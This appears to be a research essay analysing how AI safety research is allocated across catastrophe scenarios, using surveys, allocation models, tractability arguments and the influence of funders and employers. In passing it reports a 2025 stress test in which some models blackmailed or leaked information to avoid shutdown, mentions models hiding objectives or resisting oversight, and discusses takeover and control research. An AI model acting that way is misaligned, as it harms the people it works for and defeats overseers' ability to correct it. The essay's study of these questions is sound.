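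Even apart from the small samples, the promise scores are a rough guide. A rating of 4 means "agree" and 2 means "disagree", so multiplying ratings treats an area rated 4 as twice as important as one rated 2. The scale also can't separate moderate disasters from the worst ones. If solving one area would prevent an accident that kills 200 people and solving another would prevent human extinction, a respondent could strongly agree that both would reduce the risk of severe harm and give each a 5.

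The survey has almost nothing on concentration of power, the scenario that summit attendees most wanted to see more work on. Methods for mitigating it were one of the 105 areas, but O'Brien and colleagues dropped this area and 28 others because two or fewer people had rated their importance or their tractability. The lack of ratings may reflect who was invited more than the subject itself, since respondents were mostly computer scientists and the area was one of four listed under accountability, none of which got enough ratings.

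### Alignment researchers in 2024

Interpretability did much better in an older survey. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited by AE Studio through a post on LessWrong. The researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability. They were less enthusiastic about practical methods for existing kinds of AI, such as removing deception or editing a model, less still about plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves, and least about theoretical work.

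These researchers rated how promising each direction was but didn't say whether it should grow. A person can find every direction promising, or think a promising one already has enough people. Respondents generally didn't believe that alignment research was on track to succeed or that it covered the plausible approaches well, so even someone excited about interpretability could have wanted the next researcher to try something else.

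Berg and colleagues suspected that evaluations and interpretability were popular because researchers could make quick, measurable and prestigious progress on them. They didn't test this idea, and their company, AE Studio, has a stake in it because it pursues neglected approaches, most of which it expects would fall into the unpopular theory category. But O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also preferred evaluation and monitoring to theory, so the preference itself doesn't rest only on AE Studio's survey.

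The three surveys don't show that researchers lost interest in technical work between 2024 and 2026, since the same person could have answered all three without changing their mind. Most of AE Studio's respondents had been in the field for less than two years, and they compared technical directions with one another. The summit attendees were leaders who compared technical research as a whole with advocacy, diplomacy and other fields.

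### A negotiated list of priorities

Governments and companies have also helped to draw up priorities, with rather different results. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a list that more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed in May 2026. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several government safety institutes. The writers circulated a draft, revised it over several rounds of comments and kept what they took to be points of broad agreement. There was no vote, so the list doesn't show how many people supported each item or what they would have cut to make room for it.

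The document names three kinds of research as critical in light of the previous year's events: preventing misuse and making society more resilient to it; making models safer when anyone can download and modify them; and evaluating, aligning and controlling AI systems that resist oversight, for example by noticing when someone is testing them. Misuse is much more prominent here than at the summit, where at least one respondent wanted to leave bioterrorism to governments. The government officials in Singapore may have seen preventing bioterrorism as their job.

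A longer list sorts the priorities into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, openly released models, and loss of control. None of them is devoted to war or seizures of power. Multi-agent research appears mainly as a way to test groups of AI agents before release and to detect coordinated misuse afterwards. Casper and Mindermann briefly discuss gradual loss of control, recommending research on how AI systems could accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence.

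For some problems on the list, even urgent ones, more research may not be the main need. Casper and Mindermann consider the science of keeping child sexual abuse material out of AI systems comparatively mature, and think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They also write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods.

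The list leaves out war and seizures of power, but this is only weak evidence that the participants thought them unlikely. The list covers only technical research, and much of the work on both would belong to policy. The writers were also looking for subjects on which rival companies and countries had a common interest. With government officials present, the participants would have found it harder to agree on research into how to stop a government from using AI to entrench itself, whatever they privately thought of the risk.

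## When uneven effort is the right response

A researcher can think war and misuse are equally likely and still want more people working on one than the other. If an extra year of work on misuse prevents more harm than an extra year on war, misuse should get more people. We therefore need to know what the best division of effort would look like before calling the field's division a mistake.

### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

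Suppose one planner divides a fixed total of effort, X, among several scenarios and wants to remove as much risk as possible. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* makes a similar simplification, in which a single funder controls all of the community's money for AI risk and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Here the planner only has to choose the split among scenarios, and maximises

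p₁·a₁·f(x₁) + p₂·a₂·f(x₂) + …, where x₁ + x₂ + … = X

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the probability of a scenario. The survey's conditional probabilities will do, because multiplying them all by the same total risk doesn't change the best split.
- x is the effort that goes to the scenario.
- f(x) is the progress that this effort produces. Returns diminish, so the curve rises more and more slowly as x grows. The model uses the same curve for every scenario.
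- a is the effectiveness of the work. If two scenarios already have equal effort and the first has twice the a, one more researcher removes twice as large a share of its risk. It combines tractability and leverage.

At the best division, moving a researcher from one scenario to another cannot help. One more unit of work on the first scenario removes p₁·a₁·f′(x₁) of risk, where f′ is the slope of the curve, or the extra progress from one more unit at the current level of effort. If that were more than the same unit would remove in the second scenario, the planner should move people to the first, and its slope would fall as they arrived. The moves stop paying when

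p₁·a₁·f′(x₁) = p₂·a₂·f′(x₂)

The split then depends on the shape of the curve. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress, and the slope is 1/x. The condition becomes p₁·a₁/x₁ = p₂·a₂/x₂, so effort should be proportional to p·a. With square-root returns, four times the effort produces twice the progress, and the slope is 1/(2√x). The condition becomes p₁·a₁/√x₁ = p₂·a₂/√x₂, so effort should be proportional to (p·a)².

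For example, if p·a is three times as large for one scenario as for another, the planner should split effort 75% to 25% under logarithmic returns and 90% to 10% under square-root returns. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so adding effort to the scenario with the larger p·a stays worthwhile for longer. If returns don't diminish at all, the planner should put all effort into the scenario with the largest p·a.

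Effort should be proportional to probability only if work on every scenario is equally effective and returns are logarithmic. If misaligned AI has a probability of 50% and conflict has a probability of 15%, and work on both is equally effective but has square-root returns, misaligned AI should get 11 times as much effort as conflict.

### Which curve is more realistic

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used logarithmic returns to compare work on different existential risks. He calculated the value of an extra unit of work by multiplying the probability of facing a risk by the chance that the unit would solve it. He assumed this chance was inversely proportional to the total resources people will have devoted to the risk by the time they need a solution. Setting the value of extra work equal across risks gives the logarithmic rule above. He warned that his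 models relied quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns and that a different curve could change the conclusions substantially.

The argument for it applies when we don't know whether a problem needs ten years of work or ten thousand. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* proposes a prior that favours no particular scale, then updates it on the work people have already done without success. The result is a Pareto distribution, under which the next doubling of effort has the same chance of solving the problem however much work came before.

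Cotton-Barratt argues that the same pattern should appear across a research field. If the field's problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, each doubling of total effort should bring roughly the same benefit. This holds whether researchers choose problems well or badly, but it can fail at the beginning and end of a field.

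The evidence is suggestive. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while resources have grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field rises with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with the square root in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress, however. AI safety is a young field, and research on AI and war is younger still, so square-root returns are a serious possibility for both.

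### The effectiveness implied by the current split

The same formulas can be used in reverse to find how effective work on misaligned AI would have to be, compared with work on conflict, for the current split to be the best one. Under the simplest sorting of the conference papers, misaligned AI has 60.4% and multi-agent safety 1.9%, a ratio of 31.8. The ratio of the probabilities is 50 to 15, or 3.33.

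- Logarithmic returns: 31.8 ÷ 3.33 ≈ 9.5
- Square-root returns: √31.8 ÷ 3.33 ≈ 1.7

The split makes sense only if work on misaligned AI is about 9.5 times as effective, assuming logarithmic returns, or 1.7 times as effective, assuming square-root returns. Few people would find a 1.7-fold difference absurd, so anyone who calls the gap irrational has to defend a view about returns, not just cite the percentages.

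A factor of 9.5 is harder to believe, though not impossible. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving by doubling the resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for the same chance, and the post argues that most problems people seriously consider are easier than that. Suppose alignment is at the baseline and tractability explains the whole factor of 9.5. The field would then need 9.5 doublings, or about 700 times as much research on conflict, for a 10% chance of solving that problem. Someone might believe this, but they would need a specific reason.

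Cotton-Barratt's model suggests an even narrower range when we know little about either problem. Its term for difficulty depends on how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span. If one problem's difficulty might span three orders of magnitude and another's six, the term differs only by a factor of two. Most of a factor of 9.5 would then have to come from other differences, such as leverage or knowing more about which alignment work will be useful.

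The calculation is also only as good as its measure of effort, and multi-agent papers are a crude stand-in for work on conflict. The implied advantage moves a long way under different assumptions:

| Assumption about effort | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sorted by closest scenario | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| Same, with interpretability (28.2% of the conference papers) left out as general-purpose work | 5 | 1.2 |
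| Same as the first row, but only a third of multi-agent papers concern conflict | 28 | 2.9 |
| Staff: 61 people on conflict, 610 on misaligned AI | 3 | 0.95 |

The last row adds 50 hypothetical governance researchers to the 11 technical staff listed under multi-agent alignment, and counts nearly all other technical staff as working on misaligned AI. With those numbers and square-root returns, conflict gets slightly more effort than it would if work on conflict and work on misaligned AI were equally effective.

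The probabilities are also averages, and no one planned how research is divided among the scenarios. Assuming logarithmic returns and equal effectiveness, a researcher who gives misaligned AI 80% and conflict 2% would want a ratio of 40 to 1, which is more uneven than the current 31.8 to 1.

Researchers could estimate effectiveness (a) directly. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts named the ten most important priorities in AI security and, separately, the ten most cost-effective. Cost-effectiveness meant importance weighed against the effort required and how much others already covered the area. With a similar survey of catastrophe scenarios, we would not have to infer effectiveness from how people currently spend their time.

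### Tractability

A researcher who changes how a model is trained can run a benchmark and learn within days whether the model lies less often, but nobody can repeatedly rerun a crisis between two nuclear powers, with and without an AI adviser, to see how often it ends in war. Fast feedback lets people discard bad ideas early, which is probably the best reason to expect more progress per year of work on misaligned AI than on AI's effect on the risk of war.

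Published research fits that explanation. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety treats harm to Black communities, examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics. More than a third of the safety papers analysed the inside of a model, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. But 97.1% of the safety papers came from venues for machine learning and natural language processing, where benchmark results are the usual evidence, so the figures partly reflect what those venues accept and can't show that ease of measurement led anyone to choose a topic.

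Research is also easier to start when the problem is clear. "Make a war over AI less likely" doesn't give a doctoral student a specific question to work on. The post on tractability quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because they had no way to attack them. One commenter on the post added that when almost nobody works on a problem, there may be a hidden obstacle. The commenter had looked for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations that worked on it. A funder who wanted research on AI and war could also find no organisations to fund.

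If tractability explained the whole allocation, however, the most popular topics should be the most tractable. Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), two safety researchers, rated research areas from one to three on the usual three factors. They considered only problems open to experiments in machine learning, so they didn't rate most work on war, but their ratings do allow a comparison among technical topics:

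| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (models that avoid gaining more power than they need) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Trojans (finding misbehaviour hidden in a model) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Interpretability, now the largest subdomain at the conferences, got the lowest rating for tractability. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that interpretability researchers had always struggled to find a solid approach and had missed their own goals. They listed the criticism that machine learning advances through metrics, which interpretability lacked. The methods have changed since then, but the specialists whom the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy surveyed in 2025 also rated the analysis of features and circuits low for tractability.

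A topic can be easy to publish on without being tractable in the model's sense, where a depends on how much risk the work removes. Ease of publication would therefore explain which topics researchers choose, but it wouldn't justify those choices.

Researchers' existing skills are a better justification for uneven effort, at least in the short run. Someone who has spent six years training neural networks would probably lose a few years by moving into nuclear strategy. But safety papers at the conferences have multiplied since 2022, so many of their authors must have joined the field or changed topic recently, and the field's skills were therefore not fixed. Most of these researchers presumably came from other parts of machine learning and would have found it much easier to move into alignment than into diplomacy.

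### Tractability as a result of past work

A subject is easier to study once somebody has built benchmarks, datasets and open-source tools for it. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook the risks of addiction to AI and the loss of skills through using it, suggests several reasons for the current allocation of effort. One is that some areas lack the datasets and benchmarks that academics need. Another is that certain harms build up over many conversations and are harder to assess than a single bad answer. More work could fix the lack of datasets, but it wouldn't make these harms appear sooner. *Brainrot* offers these reasons as suggestions for future research to check.

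Research on conflict faces both kinds of obstacle. Wars are rare and secret, and governments don't let outsiders experiment on their decisions. But researchers can build tests for bargaining, threats and broken promises among AI systems, as DeepMind did for cooperation when it built Melting Pot. Such tests are scarce at least partly because few people have worked on them.

Neglect can also make a subject easier. Hendrycks and Woodside saw "an abundance of low-hanging fruit" in power-averseness because almost nobody had tried to train models to avoid seeking power. A new researcher in a neglected area has fewer tools but also less competition for the easy discoveries. We can't tell from the size of an area alone which effect is stronger.

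The rule for the best division of researchers can mislead when early work builds the tools for later work, because it compares the value of one more researcher in each area and assumes that returns diminish from the first researcher. A commenter on the tractability post gave COVID-19 vaccines as an exception. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal. Research on conflict might have a similar threshold. Ten newcomers could spend three years writing definitions and have little to show for it, while two hundred could build shared tests and use them. In that case, the next recruit might be right to choose alignment even if moving two hundred people to conflict research would reduce the total risk.

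Cotton-Barratt used a second model to explore the value of early growth. It assumes that work on a risk attracts more work later, so raising the total amount of past work by 1% keeps the total 1% higher from then on. One extra person would add about 9% to the 11 staff in multi-agent alignment but less than 1% to the 122 in interpretability. If past work in each area is roughly proportional to its current staff, multi-agent alignment gains much more from each recruit. However, Cotton-Barratt thought attention probably wouldn't keep growing exponentially until people needed a solution, and a subject gains nothing from this effect if early work on it never attracts more.

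Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, generally favoured leaving specialised research until later, but allowed that some early research could make a subject respectable and bring in mainstream academics. On that view, the first papers on a neglected scenario may be valuable mainly for the people they attract, and a survey question about what $10 million would achieve in two years will miss most of that value.

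### Which scenario comes first

It seems natural to work first on whichever catastrophe would happen first, because if it destroys the world, the later ones can't happen. The survey's probabilities already include part of this effect. Clarke and colleagues asked what had caused the catastrophe, so a scenario that tends to come later gets a lower probability because another may happen first.

Those probabilities can even overstate the value of preventing the earlier scenario. Suppose scenario A has a 20% chance of happening in the 2030s and, if the world survives, scenario B has a 20% chance of happening in the 2040s. The total risk is 36%, with 20 points from A and 16 from B, so the probabilities conditional on a catastrophe are 56% for A and 44% for B. But completely preventing either scenario would lower the total risk by the same 16 points, to 20%, because some of the worlds saved from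 A would go on to suffer B.

A better reason to favour early scenarios is that fewer people will have time to work on them. Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world in which it takes 20 to 70 years. He used median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

- Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI.
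- Current work on early AI was 1.5 times as relevant, since people could see more clearly what they would need.
- Late AI would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, even though early AI was much less likely. The second model, which counts only the effect on growth, gave 0.66, so extra work on late AI was more valuable. Cotton-Barratt had only five to eight estimates for each number, and they varied so much that replacing one person's figures with another's could reverse the conclusion.

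Ord's essay also supports working on near risks. He thought research on a distant danger might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because people could easily choose the wrong risk or approach. Helping a field grow or improving its direction, however, could be worth ten times as much if done early. When he wrote, experts expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. Many researchers now expect it within a decade, which weakens his case for waiting.

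It is much less clear that misaligned takeover would come before the other scenarios. The 2020 survey didn't ask for dates. Helping a group make a pathogen may require less capable AI than seizing control from everyone, and a government could start a war over AI that its rival hasn't built yet. The argument from timing therefore supports prioritising early dangers in general, but doesn't particularly support the current emphasis on misalignment.

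### Work that helps in several scenarios

Research on AI systems would deserve extra weight if it also reduced the risk of war and misuse. Casper and Mindermann organise research by layer of defence rather than by scenario. Their four layers are assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, monitoring and intervening after release, and making society more resilient. A monitoring tool could catch a model hiding its goals or a person using the model to plan an attack.

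Such overlap has a limited effect, even under an assumption very generous to alignment research. If alignment research reduced the risks of misuse and conflict as well as it reduces misalignment, it would address 80% of the probability rather than 50%, counting misuse and conflict at 15% each. The advantage it needs over work on conflict to justify the split would then fall from 9.5 to about 6 under logarithmic returns, and from 1.7 to 1.1 under square-root returns. Overlap could therefore justify nearly all of the split if returns follow a square root, but not if they are logarithmic.

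A stronger reason to hesitate before moving people into multi-agent research is that some of it may do little for safety. Andrew Critch (2020), an AI safety researcher, wrote that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complex behaviour of multi-agent systems. Yet in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he gave research on training several AI systems together only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and feared that AI systems might learn to cooperate in ways that exclude people.

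Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10, partly because institutions that rely heavily on AI might become opaque to one another, and being able to inspect each other's systems could help them cooperate. His scores are subjective and six years old, but they show that a researcher who fears conflict could have a coherent reason to study the inside of a single model.

Critch did not think the same about alignment in general, and gave preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, 1 out of 10. He argued that making systems obey their users also makes them easier to sell, which speeds up deployment and leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. If he is right, some alignment research makes conflict more likely, and the planner should subtract that harm from the research's value. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a different trade-off,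 between the dangers of highly competent systems aimed at the wrong thing and those of incompetent systems. For example, a developer who keeps a model ignorant of politics so that it can't manipulate officials might end up with one that gives them bad advice in a crisis.

### Effort by governments and companies

Cotton-Barratt's measure of resources includes everyone's work, weighted by its relevance to the problem. AI safety researchers do a small part of the work to prevent war, alongside diplomats, intelligence agencies and arms-control inspectors. If returns are logarithmic, a planner who controls only the AI safety community should make the total resources for each scenario, including outsiders' work, proportional to p·a.

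Suppose the community has 1,000 people, work on every scenario is equally effective, and only misaligned AI and conflict matter, with probabilities of 50% and 15%. If outsiders do nothing, about 770 people should work on misaligned AI and 230 on conflict. Now suppose outsiders already do as much relevant work on conflict as 300 members of the community would. The best division of the combined 1,300 is 1,000 for misaligned AI and 300 for conflict. Outsiders already cover the 300 for conflict, so the community should put all of its own people on misaligned AI.

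Governments employ far more than 300 people to prevent wars, which is a strong argument for the current split. Its weakness is that their expertise may not be relevant. A diplomat who can negotiate limits on missiles may not know how to verify limits on training AI models, or how an automated adviser behaves under pressure. Governments are also often parties to the conflict, and officials who try to win an arms race may make war more likely, even if they officially work on security.

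The argument for leaving work to others also applies to alignment. Critch expected preference learning to score 0 out of 10 for neglect by 2030, and out-of-distribution robustness (reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions) to score 1, because companies need both to sell products. Arb Research's estimate that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment suggests that commercial effort is already large. Safety researchers therefore have a strong case for leaving work on everyday obedience to companies. The case is weak for research on deception that would appear only in future systems, because companies have much less reason to fund it.

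Unlike a single planner, separate funders may also each leave a scenario alone because they expect someone else to cover it. If an AI safety funder assumes that foreign ministries are studying AI and war, and the ministries assume that AI experts are, both can follow the rule while nobody studies the subject.

### Where added work changes the outcome

Extra research on a problem does little if the problem will be solved anyway or if no realistic amount of research would solve it. A scenario's probability includes the second case, in which catastrophe is likely because the problem is so hard. A researcher can therefore be very worried about a scenario and still have good reason to work on something else.

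MIRI, for example, saw no promising way to attack the core problem of AI risk, according to a summary by Rob Bensinger that a reader passed on in a comment on the tractability post. Suppose half of the 50% for misaligned AI lies in worlds where more research would make no difference. That leaves 25% open to influence. If all of the 15% for conflict is open to influence, the ratio of misaligned AI to conflict falls to 1.67. To justify the current split under logarithmic returns, alignment research in the remaining worlds would then have to be 19 times as effective as work on conflict. With square-root returns, it would have to be 3.4 times as effective.

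Researchers who think alignment is difficult but feasible would reach the opposite conclusion. They might expect the safety of the first very capable systems to depend on a few more good methods, and companies to adopt those methods quickly because they employ the researchers. Most work on conflict affects outcomes less directly. For example, a reliable way to verify a treaty won't prevent conflict if neither government wants the treaty.

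Critch answers that objection by arguing that research can affect what governments ask for. Regulators rarely demand things that look technically impossible. Companies can easily claim that nobody could meet a demand if the necessary method is ten years of research away, but this is harder to claim if the method is one year away or already exists. The same could apply to treaties. Two governments that distrust each other might never start negotiating over military AI as long as their advisers say that compliance can't be checked. Researchers who develop a way to check it may have no influence on either government for years, then have a great deal once a crisis makes both sides want an agreement.

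## How early ideas, funders and employers shaped the research

Path dependence predicts two things that tractability and leverage do not. Scenarios that became well known early should get more research than later ones that are equally likely and equally easy to work on. When researchers change their minds about which scenarios are likely, their research should be slow to change.

Suppose two scenarios differ only in that one became famous ten years earlier. A student choosing a thesis topic will find more supervisors, grants and papers to cite for the older one. Part of that advantage is real, because earlier researchers have built tools that make the older scenario easier to study. The rest is path dependence, since the student picks the older scenario because the supervisor works on it, and the supervisor picked it before anyone had described an alternative.

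### The order in which the scenarios appeared

Takeover by misaligned AI came first. Clarke and colleagues credit the original scenarios to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The main texts appeared in this order:

- **2008 and 2014:** Yudkowsky and then Bostrom described AI systems that rapidly seize control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, lists both among the conventional accounts of an AI catastrophe.
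- **2016 and 2018:** Holden Karnofsky wrote about misuse and Allan Dafoe about war, in the texts to which the 2020 survey referred its respondents.
- **March 2019:** Christiano published *What failure looks like*. He called the powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators a stereotype, and thought failure would probably look different.
- **March 2021:** Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, with stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, group or AI system is the cause. The processes in the title are ones that continue in much the same way whoever carries out each part, such as wars and economies. He had recommended research on multi-agent problems four months earlier, but without concrete stories of extinction.
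- **January 2025:** In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence over society through incremental AI development, without any single transformative advance.

The conference papers fit this order, with misaligned AI first, misuse second and multi-agent safety far behind. But three scenarios can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match one time in six. Tractability also predicts this ranking.

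The dates are also less clear than they appear in the list. Christiano wrote that none of the concerns in his essay was new. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals, cites work by Marvin Minsky from 1986 and Bernardo Huberman from 1988 as forerunners of research on multi-agent risks. If the amount of research on an idea depended on when it was first described, multi-agent safety would have had a head start of decades over Bostrom's scenario. The date when safety researchers started to take an idea seriously seems to matter more. That date is harder to establish, and one of the main signs of it is how much they worked on the idea, which is what we are trying to explain.

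The 2020 survey provides better evidence. On average, respondents considered the five scenarios about equally likely, yet Clarke and colleagues thought that "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the others. Most of the others were only a few years old, and most of the writing about them was in blog posts, which lacked the detail of a book or the rigour of peer review. Tractability doesn't explain this difference well, because a careful book about how AI could lead to war doesn't require a benchmark and isn't obviously harder to write than one about takeover.

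A famous story can also draw attention away from other scenarios. One reader of Christiano's essay worried that people would remember a vivid account of a single risk and come to see it as the main or only danger. Bostrom's scenario was published five years before Christiano's essay, so it could already have had this effect.

The delay for gradual loss of control was longer. Christiano described a version of it in a 2019 blog post, and a small academic literature followed about six years later. *Why do we need social singularity?* treats gradual disempowerment as a recent class of scenario and cites four accounts of it, all from 2025. Path dependence could explain the delay, or the scenario may have become more believable once companies and governments had started to hand real decisions to AI systems.

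### What happened when beliefs changed

By 2020, most of the survey's respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. If earlier choices strongly shaped later research, the work closest to that scenario should have continued despite the lower estimates.

Agent foundations is probably the best test. MIRI turned to this mathematical work in 2013, hoping to understand an idealised agent before anyone built a powerful one. The 2026 genealogy of research directions has few entries for it after 2021. In 2024, MIRI, the organisation with the longest history in the subject, moved from technical research to communications and policy. According to Delaney and colleagues, it had become pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time, which amounts to a judgement of low tractability.

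The genealogy records more events per year in foundations and strategy research than it did early on, but they make up a smaller share of the total. They account for six of the nine events (67%) from 2005 to 2013, and about five of at least 82 (6%) in the two and a half years from 2024 to mid-2026. Their share fell because the compiler recorded many more events of other kinds, with technical safety rising to about 60%.

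The compiler warns that these counts reflect how much was recorded, which may differ from how much happened. Recent years have especially many entries because the compiler filled them in from original documents, whereas much of the information on 2005 to 2015 came from retrospectives. The compiler also calls any explanation of why one direction replaced another "an argument open to dispute". Although the genealogy is good evidence that new kinds of research appeared, it doesn't reliably show that the old ones shrank.

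We also shouldn't expect the fall in belief in "Superintelligence" to have reduced research on misaligned AI very much. A researcher who switched from believing in Bostrom's scenario to believing in Christiano's would still want to know what goes on inside a model, and could keep the same job. This makes the second prediction of path dependence hard to test on alignment research as a whole.

### Funders

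Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is credited in the acknowledgments of 120 conference papers on safety, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. If Open Philanthropy's staff favoured one scenario, there was no other philanthropic funder of similar size to offset that preference.

But 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers at the conferences, and 20% of those with a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder. So the funder's preferences could have strongly shaped the dedicated safety organisations while having little direct effect on the conferences.

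Open Philanthropy's early grants, as recorded in the genealogy, appear to have supported more than takeover research. Its spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI for general support. The grant helped OpenAI grow but was not for work on a particular scenario. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose subjects include international competition over AI.

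Funding came before research on some topics and after it on others. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, before the group had settled on a formal agenda for research on control. For evaluations, the research came first. The evaluation group ARC Evals started in 2022, but the genealogy lists no individual grants for evaluations before 2024. Interpretability has about 37 times as many preprints as would be expected from its grants at the field's average rate, though many grants are missing from the list.

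The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 provides a rough test of how much research depends on a funder. The fund had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety in about six months. Safety preprints still rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the month the fund collapsed, which drew many new people to the subject, and some researchers were still spending grants they had already received. The total also doesn't show whether some topics lost more than others.

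### Employers

Companies could shape research through what they hire people to do. Delaney and colleagues studied papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and asked whether each area of research would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its products more useful.

Work on human feedback, the largest area, makes chatbots less likely to offend people or break rules on harmful content, and much more helpful to customers. The researchers expected companies to concentrate on methods that were ready to use and do less work on speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

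These incentives differ from path dependence. A company that sells chatbots would pay for research on human feedback even if Bostrom had never written his book. If its products change, its research should change soon afterwards, whereas path-dependent research would take longer to change.

Interpretability research seems to owe more to history than to commercial incentives, since few customers notice progress in it and better methods might encourage governments to introduce demanding rules. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the interest in it might come from Anthropic's values and history, because the company had written 12 of the 17 interpretability papers they counted (they give the total as 19 elsewhere). Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had worked on interpretability before the company existed. However, a knowledgeable reader said that the study had missed about half of Google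 DeepMind's interpretability work, so Anthropic's share was probably smaller than it seemed.

The study named three areas that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to take up: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. The three have developed quite differently since the count ended in July 2024.

Delaney and colleagues saw several reasons for a company not to build "model organisms", which are models made to misbehave for research. News of a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public or give regulators evidence for new rules, and a company that knew about a danger would be easier to sue for negligence. One reader objected that regulators would have less reason to act if researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and failed.

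Anthropic has continued to work on model organisms against the usual incentives. Delaney and colleagues had said it might, noting that its researchers pioneered the approach. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which some researchers hid an objective in a model and others had to uncover it. In June 2025 it published stress tests of 16 models, some of which resorted to blackmail or leaked information to avoid being shut down. The second study is only loosely an example of model organism research because it tested existing models. Work on the topic is still rare at the conferences.

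Companies have weaker reputational and regulatory incentives to study multi-agent safety because it may be unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems interact and something goes wrong. They might also need to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns. But Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant as companies built systems that act on their own.

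That seems to be happening at Google DeepMind, at least. Its paper *Distributional AGI Safety* discusses the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems rather than from a single one. Google DeepMind is also one of the funders of the 2026 call for proposals. This looks like a response to changing products, which fits the incentive explanation better than path dependence.

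**Safety by design** is the search for kinds of AI that would be safer from the start, for example because someone could prove that they stay below a certain level of risk. Delaney and colleagues thought this work was too slow and too far from current products for companies, and most of the visible support has come from elsewhere. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. In June 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build an AI system without goals of its own to oversee other systems. The area lost MIRI when it left agent foundations, which the study also counted as safety by design.

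### Growth from outside the field

Most recent safety papers at the conferences have no known link to the organisations that could have steered them. The share with a known link fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 16% in 2026. This is the best evidence against the idea that a few funders and employers determine what the field studies.

Newcomers might still inherit the field's priorities by reading its papers. Between 2021 and 2025, preprints on interpretability increased about 9.5-fold, and safety preprints as a whole increased about 11-fold. The two figures come from separate keyword searches, so the comparison is rough, but interpretability seems to have kept a fairly steady share of the field. This could have happened because newcomers copied the topics they found, or because they judged the topics independently and reached the same conclusions as earlier researchers.

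Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain among the early conference papers, although the best-known scenario was a takeover by misaligned AI. Machine-learning researchers had already spent years studying how small changes to an image could fool a model, and they apparently brought that subject with them. This suggests that the early research grew out of existing work in computer vision rather than Bostrom's ideas.

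The tracker's data are public, so someone could compare the topics of papers with and without a known backer. If the two groups had nearly the same mix of topics, it would be hard to argue that funders and employers caused the imbalance. If multi-agent papers were much more common among those without a known backer, that argument would be stronger.

New topics have also grown quickly. By September 2025, three years after ARC Evals started, evaluations had about nine times as many full-time staff as multi-agent alignment. Critch had called for more multi-agent research in November 2020, before ARC Evals existed, so the age of the idea did not decide which of these two topics got more effort.

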